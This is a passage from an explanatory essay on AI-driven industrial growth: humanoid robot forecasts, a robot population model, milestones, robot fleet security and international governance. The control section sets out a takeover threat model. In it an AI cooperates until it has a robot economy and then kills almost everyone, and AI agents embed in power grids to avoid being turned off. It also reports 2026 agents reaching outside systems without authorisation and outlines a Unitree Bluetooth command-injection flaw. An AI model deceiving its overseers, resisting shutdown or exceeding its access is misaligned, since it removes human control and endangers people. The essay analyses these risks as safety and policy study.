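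Robotics has a similar problem with data. If good robot AI needs millions of robots to gather data, but nobody will buy millions of robots until the AI is good, progress could be slow even with plenty of chips. Tesla hopes to ease this problem with its first Optimus robots.

Chipmaking depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, and that a capable enough AI could work much of it out by experiment. Her answer is plausible for adjusting a machine, but less so for lessons that can only be learned from a finished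 wafer.

### Independent forecasts

Cotra and Lee also forecast something very close to self-expanding production, in which AI systems with their own mines, factories and robots could keep growing in number if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never does. Neither makes robots, so their forecasts are more independent than Altman's or Musk's, but they are still personal judgements.

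Advocates disagree mainly about whether today's humanoids count as the start of a trend. Cotra thinks the robots' main weakness is their AI, so bodies already in production could become useful quickly. If output doubled every year from Denain and Rivière's estimate of 16,000 in 2025, and no robots wore out, the total would pass 100 million in 2037 and a billion in 2040. Lee starts counting only from a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person, and expects it to take another 10 to 20 years after that to reach 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots.

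Lee bases his caution partly on Starship, a company whose small delivery robots run on pavements. Six years before the conversation, he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not widespread. He also points out that a robot is uneconomic if its elbow motor wears out after a week. This is relevant to humanoids because the forearm was the most common point of failure in Figure's robots at BMW. Cotra's ten-year forecast covers more than humanoids, since it also allows for superintelligent AI designing tiny self-copying machines.

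The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects more than a billion humanoids in use by 2050, with slow adoption until the mid-2030s. Brooks, by contrast, doubts that humanoids with even minimal dexterity will be profitable within ten years. Both could be right about the next decade, since most of the growth Morgan Stanley forecasts comes later.

### When androids would outnumber people

Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, turn the bank's forecast into a population model. If *a* is the number of humanoids in billions, then

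d*a*/d*t* = (*q_M* + *r_M* *a*) exp(*K_M* *a*^*γ*) + *μa* exp(*K_R* *a*)

The first term describes production organised by people. The second describes robots helping to make more robots.

| Parameter | Meaning | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *q_M* | Production that doesn't depend on how many robots exist | Fitted |
| *r_M* | How strongly human-run production grows with the number of robots | Fitted |
| *K_M* and *γ* | How growth slows as robots become common | Fitted |
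| *r_A* | New robots that each robot helps to make per year | Hypothetical |
| *δ_A* | Rate at which robots retire | Hypothetical |
| *K_R* | Whether robots get better or worse at making robots as their number rises | Hypothetical |
| *μ* | Net growth from robots making robots, equal to *r_A* − *δ_A* if *K_R* is zero | Hypothetical |

Zaccone and colleagues fitted their equation to an adoption scenario rather than historical data. The scenario starts with 10,000 humanoids in 2025, ends with a billion in 2050, and takes the shape of the curve between them from Morgan Stanley's forecast for the United States. A close fit therefore shows that the equation can reproduce the scenario, but isn't evidence that the scenario is right. The early figures already look low. The equation implies about 34,000 humanoids in 2026, while Bank of America expects companies to ship 90,000 this year alone. However,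 Zaccone and colleagues find that the starting number has little effect on the later results.

If robots do not make robots, the model gives 137 million humanoids in 2040 and just under four billion in 2100, still fewer than the 10.2 billion people the United Nations projects for that year.

The second term changes this quite easily. With *K_R* at zero, robots sustain their numbers if each one helps make more than one other in its working life. If this starts in 2050, a net growth rate of 0.03 a year is enough for parity by 2100. At that rate, a robot that lasts ten years must help make 1.3 others. Parity in 2050 requires a net rate of 0.269 a year from 2035, which Zaccone and colleagues call a deliberately extreme stress test, not a forecast.

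Binder's economy would pass that test. It grows at 0.32 a year at emergency utilisation, even after he allows for delays, depletion and consumption. The assumption that robots can take over production by 2035 is the extreme part of the 2050 date, rather than how fast they multiply afterwards. The model can't show whether they will take over by then, because it uses a single number to represent mining, chipmaking, assembly and everything else. As Zaccone and colleagues acknowledge, full autonomy would require robots to complete all of those linked chains.

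### Milestones so far and milestones to watch

Advocates' predictions about AI's intellectual abilities have held up better than their predictions about factories. In June 2025, Altman expected AI systems that could produce novel insights to arrive in 2026. In August 2026, Binder reported that AI had begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics. By contrast, Tesla missed its target of 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025, and Foxconn's humanoids in Houston started work late and on simpler tasks than planned. AgiBot's rapid growth in shipments is a partial exception.

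*AI 2027* places its first big milestone, a superhuman coder, in March 2027. Binder writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, which is a large step towards that milestone. But reaching it requires AI to do the best coder's whole job, including deciding what to write and noticing when it is wrong.

The thresholds in the next table are judgements, based on company targets where those exist.

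| Milestone | Would suggest earlier dates | Would suggest later dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI coding, 2027 | AI does the best coders' whole job by the middle of the year | It still needs frequent correction at the end of the year |
| Humanoid productivity, end of 2027 | A customer measures 80% of human output and few interventions | Robots remain at about half human speed, or only makers publish figures |
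| Optimus, end of 2027 | Tesla makes thousands a week and outside customers reorder | Most robots are still collecting training data |
| Server assembly, 2027 | Robots fit loose cables on a production line with 99.5% success | People still connect them, or designers remove the cables instead |
| Robot parts, 2028 | Robots do most of the work of making gears, screws and hands | Robots mainly move materials around |
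| EUV machines, 2028 | ASML ships well over 110 | ASML or Zeiss falls short of current plans |

Removing cables would be little evidence of whether robots could do the same kind of work elsewhere. Lee considers the number of humanoids in use an important sign in itself. If robots improve quickly but companies still buy few humanoids, he would conclude that specialised machines are doing 95–99% of each job and people the rest. Cotra gives less weight to the robots' shape than to how much of the supply chain they take over.

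She would also like someone to count the people that today's AI systems depend on, from miners to fab engineers, and to repeat the count as automation spreads. She guesses the total is tens of millions. If it fell while chip output kept rising, that would be much stronger evidence for the early dates than any production target for robots.

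## Control, security and the distribution of power

Cotra would like someone to count the people that AI systems depend on, a number that matters for safety as well as for forecasting. An AI system that attacked humanity today would lose the people who make its chips, run its power stations and repair its cooling pumps. Self-expanding production would remove that restraint. It would also reduce governments' need for workers and soldiers, and could give the first country to build it a large military advantage.

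### Dependence on people as a check

In an essay from January 2026, Cotra argues that AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before they killed everyone, because otherwise they would destroy themselves too. The broader argument about loss of control has four steps:

1. A future AI system may have goals that conflict with people's interests, and be able to make long-term plans.
2. While people maintain its hardware, harming them on a large scale would endanger its own upkeep.
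3. Self-expanding production would let machines do that maintenance and build their own replacements.
4. The system could then act against people without shutting itself down.

One ending of *AI 2027* follows this pattern. The AI cooperates until it has a large robot economy, and only then kills almost everyone.

The argument depends heavily on its first step, that an AI system would have a motive to harm people. Robot factories could let a system do without people, but they would not give it that motive. The second step, that dependence on people deters a system from harming them, holds only if the system aims to keep running and understands what it needs. Dependence would not stop a system that made a catastrophic mistake. Opinions about the overall danger differ enormously. Grilo guesses that the chance of human extinction in the next ten years is about one in ten million, while Cotra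 thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within that time.

The check would weaken well before robots did everything. Cotra expects a confusing period in which people still do scattered jobs in the supply chain and nobody knows how hard those people would be to replace. In a conversation with Lee, she asks whether a thousand unskilled workers could be enough, wearing cameras and earpieces so that AI could tell them what to do. Lee disagrees and thinks it would take tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. If robots do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be there to do the rest.

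An AI system could bribe or threaten a thousand people, but would find it much harder to control tens of millions in dozens of countries. But large numbers offer protection only if those people know they are needed and can act together. A technician who replaces a pump at a power station can't tell which AI systems the station powers, and would lose wages by refusing the work.

A shortage of rare parts would limit an automated economy's growth more than its survival. Suppose its chips last six years and it has stockpiled enough spares for another six. It could run at its present size for 12 years without a working fab, but it couldn't expand. Lee guesses that restarting the fabs without their staff might take decades, which suggests that 12 years would not be long enough. But an AI system could wait to act until it had both the stockpile and a fab of its own.

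People can also cut a data centre's power, stop its fuel deliveries or refuse to repair it. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to shut a system down, yet have no workable way to manage without it. If one AI system ran the trucks, the grid and the hospitals' supplies, switching it off could kill people within days. The paper recommends independent fallback systems, people who keep their expertise, and regular tests of handing over to them. All of these cost money, and a company whose robots do the work more cheaply has little reason to pay people to stay in practice.

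AI systems could also gain influence without robots. In the first stage of the industrial explosion that Forethought describes, AI directs human workers, so it could manage much of the economy while people still did the physical work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who warns that savvy agents could embed themselves in power grids and financial systems to become hard to turn off. It also quotes David Dalrymple, another researcher, who puts an irrecoverable loss of control through economic competition or psychological manipulation 1–5 years away, but human extinction 10–20 years away.

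Cotra accepts that AI might take over the world while still needing people for important physical tasks. AI's dependence on people is therefore a fairly good reason to think that it won't deliberately kill everyone soon, but it gives little reason to think that people will stay in charge. She suggests asking how a hostile system would try to become self-sufficient, because its early steps might be visible.

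### Security of robot fleets

A person might be able to misuse a robot workforce by hacking it, even if the AI running it isn't hostile. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre described a flaw in several Unitree robots, including the G1 and H1 humanoids. Owners use Bluetooth to tell a new robot which Wi-Fi network to join. Every robot used the same encryption keys for this, so anyone who extracted them from one could connect to the others. An attacker could then enter a command in place of the network's name, and the robot would run it with full control of its computer. An infected robot could then infect others within Bluetooth range. Unitree said later that month that it had fixed most of the problems.

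Around the same time, researchers at the security company Alias Robotics reported that a G1 sent data about its condition to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its owner. Neither finding involved an attack on a working factory, and many G1s belong to laboratories. But factories will have the same problems if robot makers reuse keys or send out data without permission.

Robots that run the same AI model could also all fail at once. Suppose each of a million robots has a 1% chance of a serious software failure each year. If the failures are independent, about 10,000 robots fail each year and the others can repair them. If instead the same unusual input makes every robot fail, there is a 99% chance of no failures in a given year and a 1% chance of losing the whole fleet. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but if the supply chain relies on robots to repair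 robots, only losing the whole fleet could stop it completely.

Software updates create a similar weakness, even without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Technicians had to fix many of them by hand, which would be difficult in a plant with no technicians. A malicious update could be worse, because anyone who controlled the update system could give every robot the same instructions.

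Makers can reduce these risks with methods that other industries already use:

- Each robot should have its own keys and accept only updates that the maker has digitally signed. Several people should have to approve each signature.
- New software should go to a small group of robots first. This catches ordinary faults, though malicious code could wait until the whole fleet had it.
- Factories should run different models on different groups of robots, so that one flaw can't stop them all.
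- A separate controller should limit speed and force, and people should be able to change those limits only at the robot itself.

The third measure conflicts with the industry's economics, because robot makers want every machine to learn from every other, which is easiest when the whole fleet runs one model. A separate controller also gives incomplete protection, because a two-legged robot may fall when someone stops it.

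Several times in 2026, AI agents in tests or training reached real outside systems without authorisation. An agent in charge of machines might therefore also go beyond its instructions, and software restrictions alone may not stop it if the software has flaws like Unitree's. These incidents do not show that the agents wanted to control anything physical. A hijacked humanoid would also be no more capable than one working normally, and humanoids in 2026 are slow and often need help. The danger will grow as robots improve, because the improvements would also make them more useful to whoever took them over.

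### A lead that doubles every year

Binder argues that full automation would also upset the balance of power between countries. If output doubles every year, a country that starts two years ahead of an equal rival produces four times as much. It could turn that output into shells and drones without taking workers from other work, and would need fewer soldiers to use them. A country with a small population could therefore become a major military power if it had enough raw materials. American war planners funded early input-output tables for a related purpose, to learn how quickly industry could switch to making arms.

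The fourfold figure depends on the growth rate. At Binder's 20-month doubling time for an economy that reinvests half its output, a two-year lead amounts to a factor of 2.3. Including construction lags and depletion lengthens the doubling time to 26 months and reduces the factor to 1.9. The factor would be smaller still early in the transition, when doubling takes longer.

The country with the best AI would not necessarily end up with the most factories, because starting size matters too. China makes close to 30% of the world's manufactured goods by value, and the United States about 17%. If both could double their output every year, a two-year head start for the United States would make its output a little over twice China's, while a two-year head start for China would make its output about seven times that of the United States.

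A larger economy doesn't guarantee military dominance either. Forethought suggests in its podcast notes that twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology. That may hold if the extra output pays for research. But Binder's model assumes technology stays the same, so twice the factories would produce twice as many of today's weapons. Four times as many drones would be a huge advantage in a conventional war, but a much smaller one against a country that could retaliate with nuclear missiles.

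### Whether authoritarian states would gain

Davidson and colleagues think authoritarian countries might have an advantage if AI progress came to depend on building more chip factories. They name China and Saudi Arabia as countries willing and able to expand industry quickly. Authoritarian governments can override local objections and may be able to make their people save more. In the podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether such countries could lose the race to human-level AI but win the industrial race that followed.

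The savings advantage looks modest. In Binder's model of the transition with half-year construction lags, electricity output first doubles only a year earlier if 50% of output is saved instead of 30%. Permits could make a bigger difference, since a mine can spend longer waiting for approval than under construction. But democracies can also act quickly when they feel threatened, as American fighter production in the Second World War showed.

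Davidson and colleagues also give a reason why a single country might not dominate. If better software alone produced very rapid progress, whoever owned the most chips and the best algorithms could pull far ahead. If progress also needed mines, power stations and fabs, everyone who controlled an essential part of the industrial base would have some power over that progress. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect power to be spread most widely in the second case, which is also the one that might favour authoritarian states.

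Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether a leading country could overcome this. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them never changes. But if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, a small lead widens by itself. The essay uses the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting output and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. With *k* at 0.1, a country that starts with an output of 2 reaches 10 after four years, while one that starts at 1 reaches only 1.67. The larger economy goes from twice the size of the smaller one to six times. The equation gives infinite output after five years, so it can describe only part of the process.

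Trade weakens the argument because the United States produces only about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow alone, the countries producing the other three-quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or alliance would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world this way. The essay describes this as plausible, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and the United States and its allies already produce more than half. But no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to relearn much of what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips.

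In Forethought's essay, the most serious obstacle to a leader outgrowing the rest of the world is the spread of its technology. Even if American companies had the best AI, most of the world's factories and manual workers would be in other countries. American AI might direct workers in Germany to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots there. Blocking sales of AI to other countries would cost American companies a lot of money. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology.

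A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that people leak and steal secrets at a human pace, so spies wouldn't become 100 times as fast if a leader's technology advanced 100 times as fast as normal. This is a good point about new inventions, but it matters less for the first doublings in Binder's model, which use only known methods that a rival could copy without stealing anything. Stolen software could also help a rival catch up. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo calls it quite plausible that China would steal an advanced American AI model.

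A report from the American research organisation RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AI that has become lasting. This happens when better AI, its use across the economy and reinvestment of the gains reinforce one another. By this definition, a country with the best model in a laboratory could still waste its lead if it was slow to build and use robots.

### What citizens could still bargain with

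Binder compares a fully automated country to a state that lives off oil. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given them a reason to listen. A ruler with enough oil revenue can ignore the public, and often does. Binder warns that every country could become like this if robots did all the work and most of the fighting.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist interviewed by Robert Wiblin, compares citizens today with English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet other people ended up with most of the new wealth. Citizens who rely on their present advantages might lose out in the same way. Duvenaud adds that kings lost power too, which offers some hope that the owners of the first robot factories may not keep control of what follows.

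The evidence from oil states is disputed. The political scientist Michael Ross finds that oil has helped authoritarian rulers stay in power since governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked individual countries over a longer period and found no general tendency for oil to make governments less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, and its public fund now holds about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per resident. Norway's case suggests that the institutions a country has before the money arrives make a big difference.

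Taxation could preserve some of the citizens' share, but not their bargaining power. The American government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes, and much of that comes from wages. If wages disappeared, it would have to tax the owners of machines, land and mines instead. It could still pay for hospitals and pensions, but politicians would depend on a few owners who could threaten to take their robots elsewhere. Land and mines would be easier to tax, though, because they can't be moved.

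Wider ownership would address this more directly. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil money, and a country could set up a similar fund with shares in automated industry. But the government could cancel the dividend, so people who depended on it would be safer with legally protected shares of their own.

Legal limits depend on the people who enforce them. In August 1991, members of the Soviet Union's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, which helped defeat a coup. Robot soldiers would offer no such protection unless their makers designed them to refuse unlawful orders. According to Forethought's essay on national dominance, a small group could seize unusual control over a country if obedient AI ran its government and economy. Requiring several independent authorities to approve the use of robot forces would help, provided such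 a group didn't control the software that checked the approvals.

People would lose leverage at different rates during the transition. If a few thousand specialists were still essential to an otherwise automated supply chain, they could stop it by striking, but everyone else would already have lost that power. In the European Center for Populism Studies' *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson says AI could also make democratic governments more responsive and help societies coordinate. The best time to secure rights and ownership is probably while most voters still have economic leverage, because afterwards they would depend on the goodwill of people who don't need them.

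### Pollution and land

Industrial growth on this scale would do a lot of environmental damage even if nobody lost control of it. To get enough copper to double everything people have built, miners would have to dig up and crush 160 billion tonnes of ore at today's grades, and nearly all of it would become waste. Mines often store this waste as wet sludge behind dams. One such dam collapsed at Brumadinho, Brazil, in 2019 and killed about 270 people. Robots could build dams faster, but the waste would still need stable storage for centuries.

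Fossil fuels would cause much more warming in later doublings of output than in earlier ones. People emit about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels. If emissions doubled every year along with output, the first three years would add roughly 380 billion tonnes and warm the planet by about 0.2°C, at the standard estimate of 0.45°C per trillion tonnes. The next three years would add eight times as much and warm it by another 1.4°C. Binder accepts that climate damage, rather than supply, would limit the use of coal and gas.

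Clean power avoids most of those emissions but takes up a lot of land. A solar farm produces very roughly 10 watts per square metre on average, so matching the 2 × 10¹³ watts that people use today would require two million square kilometres, about the area of Mexico. Electric motors waste less energy than engines, so the area needed might be half that, but it would double each time the economy did. Cement would still be a problem, because more than half of its emissions come from the limestone itself, which releases carbon dioxide when heated, whatever the source of the heat.

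Cleaner growth is slower in Binder's model. If one country used coal and doubled its output every year, while a rival that started with the same output used clean power and doubled every two years, the coal user's output would be four times its rival's after four years. Rivals would therefore be tempted to put off cleaning up. Cheap robot labour could make it easier to restore old mines and capture pollution, but companies would do this at scale only if the law required it or someone paid them.

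### Slowing or steering expansion

Governments already have several ways to slow this process down or change who benefits from it.

| Measure | What it could control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Local mines, fabs, power lines and data centres | Developers can build elsewhere |
| Limits on chip-making tools | New leading-edge fabs | Existing chips keep working |
| Inspection of large plants | Undeclared fabs and robot factories | A plant's size doesn't show how its owner will use the output |
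| Agreements between states | The race between rivals | A member can build up capacity and then leave |
| Public ownership | How much to reinvest, and who gets the rest | The government may want arms or growth more than voters do |

Permits work fastest, as the Texas pause on data-centre connections showed, though its exemptions left developers several ways around it.

Binder thinks competition would eventually defeat attempts to limit growth by restricting the robots. If one American state banned them, the factories would move to a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would have a far larger industrial base within a few years. Even an agreement between the two would fail if other countries could import or develop the technology, and the potential profits would keep growing. Kokotajlo similarly expects competition between the United States and China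 to override normal safety concerns.

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments can monitor new production because a small number of fabs make nearly all high-end AI chips. A way to make chips without huge fabs would undermine that monitoring, but new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. A leading-edge fab would also be hard to hide, because it takes years to build and its ASML machines need spare parts and expert servicing for as long as they run. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded.

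*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty under which inspectors would monitor the production of processors and high-bandwidth memory, packaging, testing and server assembly, as well as key equipment such as EUV machines. Members could usually buy AI chips from one another, but would face stricter rules on chip-making equipment, because a country could join, build a supply chain, then leave and keep making chips for years. The draft acknowledges that China's own chip industry makes its supply-chain controls less complete.

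Controls on chips, like a shortage of them, would slow Altman's plan more than they would slow an industrial explosion in general. At Binder's estimate of 130 workers per eight-GPU server, replacing a million workers would take about 7,700 servers, or 62,000 GPUs, fewer than a single large data centre holds. If replacing each worker took 1,000 times as much computing, the total would be 62 million GPUs, or several years of world production, and control over new chips would be decisive. *The Closing Window* itself finds that chips already sold are much harder to track than new ones.

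Robot factories are harder to control than fabs. They use motors, gears and machine tools that many countries make for other purposes, and a car plant can switch to making robots in less than a year. Mines are easy to see from space and slow to open, but the world has thousands of them, and most of their output goes to ordinary customers. An inspector could tell that a copper mine had doubled in size, but not whether the copper would go into houses or robots.

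Nuclear weapons are a partial precedent for restraint. Enriching uranium takes large, specialised plants, and inspections have helped limit the spread of the weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Imperfect restraint can therefore still be worthwhile. However, nuclear weapons earn their owners no money, while a country that gave up robots would also give up cheap houses, medicines and consumer goods. Binder's argument is strongest on this point. Its weakest part is the claim that the technology "could be built almost anywhere", because the chip supply chain currently can't be.

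Efforts to spread power could make monitoring harder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends distributing data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no one government or company can control them all. But if every country had its own complete supply chain, inspectors would have far more plants to watch, and none of those countries could stop another by withholding parts. Dividing the stages between countries avoids this by making each country depend on the others. One might make the lithography machines, another the memory and a third the processors.

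Such an arrangement still needs enough suppliers at every stage to survive an accident. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) warns that a second chip designer adds little security if both use the same foundry and packaging line. Each extra supplier makes the system more resilient, but also gives a country that wants to break an agreement one more place to buy from.
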